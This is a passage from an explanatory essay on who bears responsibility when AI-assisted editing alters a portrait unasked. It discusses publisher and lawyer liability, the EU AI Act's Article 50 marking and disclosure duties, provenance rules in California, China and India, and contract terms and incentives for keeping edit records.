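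The same 2019 expert group proposed that if a victim can show that a system caused the harm but not which part of it did, all the companies that supplied parts should be jointly and severally liable. The group would have looked at whether the companies marketed the parts together, how much the parts depended on each other, and whether they were made specifically for that combination. An editing program and the image model inside it would probably qualify. The freelancer would be a harder case, because a retoucher who subscribes to a tool has no say in how the developer builds or sells it. The platform almost certainly wouldn't qualify, since it accepts pictures from any program and has no agreement with the people who made them.

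## Fixing responsibility by role, in law and contract

Anyone can see that the client put the staff photograph online, even if nobody ever finds out what the freelance editor typed. The client chose the picture and could have compared it with the original before uploading it. Law and professional rules have long attached duties to acts like releasing a file unchecked, and to roles such as publisher, signatory or employer, so somebody has to answer for a mistake even if its source is never found.

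A rule of this kind settles who must answer to the employee and the public, but not who changed her face. The client may therefore still want to recover what it pays from the editor. Whether it can do so depends on their contract.

### Publishers answer for what they print

In 1908 the *Sunday Chronicle*, an English newspaper, printed a humorous sketch about a churchwarden called Artemus Jones misbehaving in Dieppe. The paper said it had made up the name. A barrister with that name sued for libel, and in *Hulton v Jones* (1910) the House of Lords upheld the jury's award of £1,750. The writer's intention didn't matter, because the newspaper had published the words and readers had taken them to refer to the barrister.

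American courts ask for more. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), even a private person who sues over a defamatory falsehood must show that the publisher was at least careless. The difference matters for an alteration that a careful person would miss. A strict rule makes the publisher pay anyway, which closes a responsibility gap as far as money is concerned, while a rule based on carelessness leaves the victim with nothing. (A portrait without a scar is unlikely to be libel in either country, so libel law is a model here and not a remedy.)

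French and Belgian law both specify whom to pursue first. The French press law of 1881 begins with the director of the publication and turns to the author only if there is no director, then to the printer, and finally to the seller. Belgium's constitution puts the author first, and if the author is known and lives in Belgium, prosecutors can't pursue the publisher, printer or distributor. The French order works even if no one finds the author. The Belgian order gives a publisher a strong reason to find the author, since naming one protects it from prosecution, but that protection would also tempt the client to name the freelancer on weak evidence.

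Press codes mostly follow the French approach. The Editors' Code of Practice, which most British newspapers accept, requires the press to take care not to publish misleading images and to correct significant distortions promptly. Editors and publishers must also make sure that outside contributors follow the code. A British newspaper that printed the altered portrait would have to correct it no matter who removed the scar, even if it was a freelancer.

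### Lawyers answer for what they sign

In American federal courts, at least one lawyer must sign every filing. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. State courts have similar rules, and one such court recently faced what looks like an unrequested change.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a lawyer filed a brief with the California Court of Appeal in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He said he had written the drafts himself and then used ChatGPT to improve the writing, not knowing that it would invent material. The court fined him $10,000. It did not need to examine his prompts, because he admitted that he hadn't read ChatGPT's output before filing it. The judges wrote that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source,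 that the responsible lawyer "has not personally read and verified".

The court also refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, because the opposing lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either. That seems a sensible way to treat a pipeline, since one person's duty to check a file before release doesn't excuse everyone who receives it from looking at it.

A federal judge in Alabama applied the same idea to a team in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025). A partner at a large firm had added unchecked citations from ChatGPT to motions that a colleague had drafted. The judge reprimanded the partner and two colleagues whose names were on the motions and who hadn't checked the additions, and she removed all three from the case. She didn't punish the firm, which had taken reasonable precautions. The court knew who had used ChatGPT, but its reasons for sanctioning the other two didn't depend on knowing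 that.

Academic publishing is also moving toward assigning responsibility by role. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) found that publishers, funders and universities broadly agree that human authors remain responsible for the final text. Brazil's national research council adopted a policy in March 2026 that explicitly extends this responsibility to plagiarism and inaccuracies the AI tool produced.

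These rules work well because checking takes little effort compared with the harm it can prevent. Looking up a case or comparing two portraits takes minutes. The rules work less well when the person who signs can't see the fault, or when the change comes after the signature. The client could have compared the editor's file with the original before uploading it, but it couldn't have checked the platform's version until the platform had published it. A fair duty to check therefore has to include looking at the published picture soon after it appears.

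### Employers answer for personal data

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The client decides why and how to use the photograph, which makes the client its "controller". A controller must keep personal data accurate and be able to show that it follows the rules. If an infringement causes damage, including distress, the controller must pay compensation unless it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

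This may be the employee's best route to compensation, because the client bears the burden of explaining what happened. It could fail, though, since a court would have to accept that a missing scar makes a portrait inaccurate. The client could also avoid liability by proving that the platform had removed the scar, but for that it would need a copy of what it uploaded.

### What article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

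Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, the official consolidated text, providers must mark generated or manipulated content in a machine-readable form. Deployers must tell people that a picture, recording or video is a deep fake no later than when they first see or hear it. Deployers must also disclose when text informing the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it.

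These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers until 2 December to comply with the marking duty for systems already on the market by then, so that duty now covers both old and new systems. Nobody has to retroactively label content that dates from before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

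The final code of practice, which came out on 10 June 2026, is voluntary, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have both judged it adequate for showing compliance. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a provider that signs the code must do:

- attach digitally signed and time-stamped metadata to the content
- embed an invisible watermark in it
- offer a detection tool, generally free of charge, that reports which kind of evidence it found

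Logs, fingerprints and a fuller history of edits are encouraged but not required. Text of fewer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, needs no watermark.

#### Whether the mark would find the maker

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), marking focuses on how content came into being, "not on who created the content", and providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose. A mark can show that AI was involved and will often point to the provider.

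The scar is a difficult case even for that limited purpose. Sharpening, lightening and minor colour corrections are exempt from marking, but substantial changes to a face are not. Suppose the editor clicks "sharpen" and the program smooths away the scar. If the program treats every sharpening request as exempt, it will leave the file unmarked, even though the result arguably needed a mark. So unrequested changes are the most likely to go unmarked.

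#### Whether the deployer is easier to find

In the invented case, the duty to disclose falls on the deployer, so deciding who should have disclosed the change requires already knowing whose software made it. The freelance editor is the deployer if they used AI on the portrait in the course of business, but the client is the deployer instead if the freelancer worked on its behalf and under its responsibility and control. A client that only commissions the work and makes no decisions about AI is not a deployer. Neither is a platform that only passes on other people's content, though it could become one by using its own AI system on the upload.

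There is also some doubt whether the portrait is a deep fake. It closely resembles a real person and looks authentic, but changing an insignificant detail may not be enough to make it one. The employee has a good argument that a facial scar isn't insignificant.

The rule for text comes much closer to basing responsibility on the decision to publish. AI-generated text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has examined its substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Spell-checking or cursory approval isn't enough. The name and contact details of whoever holds that responsibility should be easy for the public to find. The exception lapses if somebody uses AI to make a substantive change after approval. A newspaper relying on the exception therefore has to know which version its editor approved and prevent later changes.

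Article 50 has no equivalent exemption for pictures. A deployer must disclose a deep fake even if it has been carefully checked and an editor takes responsibility for it.

Enforcement could produce evidence that the employee can't get herself. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, can order a company to retain data and give access to its AI systems, and it may start an investigation after a complaint. These powers cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms, so they may apply to both the maker of the editing program and the platform. But the AI Office needs grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, and it is unlikely to prioritize a case about one smoothed cheek.

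### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. Since August 2026 they have had to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the pictures, video and audio that their systems create. As far as feasible, the disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. Text isn't covered. It is unclear whether edited photographs need the hidden disclosure, because that clause refers only to content the system "created", whereas users must have the option of a visible label on content it "created or altered".

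From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. They must tell users when the data shows AI generation, substantial AI alteration or capture by a camera, and let them inspect it. They also must not knowingly strip such data from uploads where it is technically feasible to keep it. For the staff photograph, this ban would probably matter more than the marking duty, because it would keep the editing and cropping programs' records from being lost at upload.

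The Act lets the detection tool reveal data about the system but not data that could identify a user. The identifier could still lead to an account if the provider keeps a list linking the two, but the Act doesn't require one.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, go further. They require both a visible label and a metadata record containing the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. A platform that distributes the file checks this record, labels the content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI output, and adds its own name or code and a second number. The metadata can thus show which company generated the content and which one spread it. Rules from 2023 also require providers to verify their users' real identities, so a provider with adequate logs could use the reference number to trace the portrait to a person.

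The 2023 rules also require a service that offers face editing to prompt users, before they make a change, to inform the person in the picture and obtain that person's separate consent. The prompt wouldn't stop an unrequested change, but an editor who had seen it could hardly claim to have overlooked the person pictured.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create or alter realistic synthetic pictures, video or audio must label the result and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the tool. Routine editing in good faith is exempt if it doesn't materially change the meaning. Large social media companies must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. Tool providers must also warn users that if they use the tool unlawfully, a victim who complains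 may learn their identity, as far as the law allows.

China similarly requires people who post AI-generated content to declare it. The declaration helps assign responsibility because a known account makes it at the moment of release. But an honest client who doesn't know what the editor's software did will declare the portrait genuine.

| Rules | What the mark or record identifies | Would it help to find the maker of the alteration? |
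| --- | --- | --- |
| EU | AI involvement and often the provider | It narrows the list of tools, but leaves out the creator on purpose |
| California | Provider, system, version, time and an identifier | It can match an edit to a session, and from 2027 more records should survive the upload |
| China | Generating service, distributing platform and a reference number for each | Yes, as far as an account, for authorities and companies with access to the logs |
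| India | The tool that made or altered the content | It finds the tool, and sometimes the user after unlawful use |

None of the four sets of rules requires a file to show what the user asked for, and none compensates the employee. A company can comply with all four and still release a picture that nobody looked at.

### What the parties can agree before work starts

The client and the editor can solve more of the problem with a page of contract terms than with any label. They need to agree on the terms before the job starts, because each side will want different terms once a dispute begins.

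- **A record at every hand-off.** The sender supplies the file, its hash and a signed list of edits that names any generative feature used and any face it touched. The recipient confirms the hash. Software that writes Content Credentials can do most of this, but an email is enough.
- **Retained files.** Both sides keep each file as it arrived and as it left, and the editor also keeps the working file and prompts, until an agreed date.
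- **Approval of the final copy.** The client compares the faces with the originals and approves one particular file, identified by its hash. A message that says "looks great" could refer to any version. After publication, the client checks the live picture within a day or two.
- **Warranties.** A warranty is a promise that something is true, and whoever gives it usually has to pay if it isn't, even without being careless. "No software has altered any face" makes the editor answer for the software's behaviour. "I have compared every face with the original" covers only what the editor can control.
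- **Indemnities.** An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, for example if the employee sues the client over something the editor did on purpose. It is worth no more than the money or insurance behind it.
- **A default for missing records.** If nobody can establish where the change happened, the party that can't produce its agreed records bears the loss. If both parties lack records for the same hand-off, they share it.

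Under a reasonable division, approval makes the client responsible only for changes that a comparison would have shown, and the editor remains responsible for hidden ones that arose in the editor's session. Similarly, under international sales law, a buyer who doesn't examine the goods and report a visible defect in good time loses the right to complain about it.

A list of edits to a text needs to sort them into categories. Xexéo notes that most disclosure policies don't distinguish correcting spelling from generating new content, and rarely address whether prompts, logs and drafts still exist. Xexéo proposes describing AI's role in each paragraph, including who controlled it, how someone reviewed the result and whether any record of its use remains. That is probably too much work for a whole report, but reasonable for quotations, figures and accusations.

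A contract binds only those who sign it, so the employee can still sue whomever the law allows. The terms decide only how the client and the editor divide the cost. The platform will not negotiate, so the client bears the risk of the platform's processing.

### What the default rule does to record-keeping

Suppose keeping the agreed records costs the editor €5 per job in time and storage. One job in 500 leads to a dispute over an altered picture, with a loss of €10,000. In half of these disputes, the records would show that the change happened in the editor's session, and the editor would have to pay. Without the records, nobody could prove where the change happened.

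An editor who keeps records pays €5 per job plus an average of €10 (1/500 × 1/2 × €10,000). The cost of not keeping them depends on the contract.

| Average cost to the editor per job | With records | Without records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No default rule | €15 | €0 |
| Whoever lacks the records pays | €15 | €20 |

The rule makes keeping the records €5 cheaper than deleting them; without it, an editor who cares only about money should delete everything. In general, if *c* is the cost of keeping records, *q* the chance of a dispute, *p* the chance that the records would count against the editor and *L* the loss, keeping them is cheaper when c < q × (1 − p) × L. Here the right-hand side is €10.

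The formula also shows when the rule fails. If disputes arise in fewer than one job in 1,000, deleting the files is again cheaper than keeping them. For an editor who removed the scar deliberately and knows that the records would prove it, p equals 1, and the bill is the same whether the editor keeps the records or destroys them. Forging records remains tempting, and exchanging hashes at each hand-off guards against it.

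### When the weakest party carries the risk

A €10,000 loss might only annoy the client but ruin a freelance editor who earns €200 per portrait. Since the client usually drafts the contract, it can easily write terms under which the editor warrants the software's behaviour, indemnifies everyone and loses any dispute in which a file is missing. Such a contract would make the editor a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

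Naming a responsible person can fail when the role comes without power. In the German Empire, newspapers that expected prosecution sometimes appointed a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", who was legally responsible for the paper and served any prison sentence while the real editors kept running it. The authorities could punish a named person, but the people who decided what to print had no reason to be more careful.

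Capping what the editor can owe limits its risk but weakens its incentive to keep records. With a limit of €1,000, keeping records costs the editor €6 per job (€5 of effort plus €1 of expected liability), while not keeping them costs €2. The client can restore the incentive by making records cheaper. If it provides a shared folder that saves every version automatically, and the editor's effort falls to 20 cents, keeping records costs €1.20, which is less than €2. The client, which has more money, then pays for the storage, and the editor carries a risk it can survive.

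The rule should also apply to both sides. If neither the client nor the editor has the returned file, both failed to keep it, and a term that holds only the editor responsible penalizes the editor for being the smaller party. Some courts would refuse to enforce such a term. German law, for example, restricts standard terms that shift the burden of proof onto the other side.

Even a fair default rule will sometimes make the wrong person pay, such as a freelancer whose laptop was stolen. The contract should state that a payment under the rule is not an admission of fault, so that a lost file doesn't lead to an accusation.

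### Logs that expose private information

A prompt such as "remove the scar on her left cheek" describes the employee's body, and may count as health data in the EU. Working files contain discarded versions of her face. A full session log can also reveal the editor's other clients, working hours and failed attempts. Under the GDPR, companies should hold no more personal data than they need, so it is hard to justify keeping all this for a dispute that will probably never happen.

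The GDPR can make it harder to keep evidence. A freelancer who handles the photograph on the client's instructions needs a data-processing agreement, which typically requires them to delete or return everything when the job ends. Deleting the files destroys evidence that might clear the freelancer. The agreement therefore has to be consistent with the contract for the job, for instance by having the freelancer return the working file to the client, or by setting one date after which both sides delete everything.

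Records that travel with the file raise wider concerns about privacy and speech. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that some creators don't want anyone to identify them, and that information removed from a record may still be accessible elsewhere. C2PA's own assessment of possible harms mentions enforced suppression of speech. These concerns are arguments against requiring a signed identity for publication, but they apply much less to a private record between two businesses that already know each other.

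A hash can let the editor keep the session log private while giving the client a way to check it later. Before the hand-off, the editor should add a string of random characters to the log, because somebody could otherwise guess a short prompt and test the guess against the hash. The editor then calculates a hash of the log and sends the client only the hash, from which the client can't read the log. If a dispute arises, the editor produces the log for that job, and the client checks that it still has the same hash. A match proves that the log hasn't changed since the hand-off, but not that it was complete to begin with.

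### Records that incriminate the person who kept them

The first row of the table shows why honest people get bad advice about record-keeping. When nobody else can prove anything, a careful log can only help prove its owner responsible. Companies reason the same way, as Axon did when it chose not to save Draft One's first drafts. The default rule penalizes silence, but people who are candid can still face serious consequences.

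American pilots can report their own safety mistakes to a programme that NASA runs. The Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty for a violation if it was inadvertent and not a crime, and the pilot reported it within ten days.

The client could make a similar promise. If the records show that the editor's software changed a face unasked, the editor only has to restore the picture for free, which costs them €200 in lost time. The editor remains fully liable for requested changes and owes the capped default if records are missing. With the shared folder and the €1,000 cap, an editor whose recorded changes are all accidental pays about 40 cents per job if they keep records, compared with €2 if they don't. The client gives up some money in the rare dispute but is far more likely to learn what happened.

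But the promise covers only the client's own claims. If the employee sues or a prosecutor investigates, a court may order the editor to hand over the log, and the contract can't prevent that. The client should tell the editor this before asking them to keep a log.
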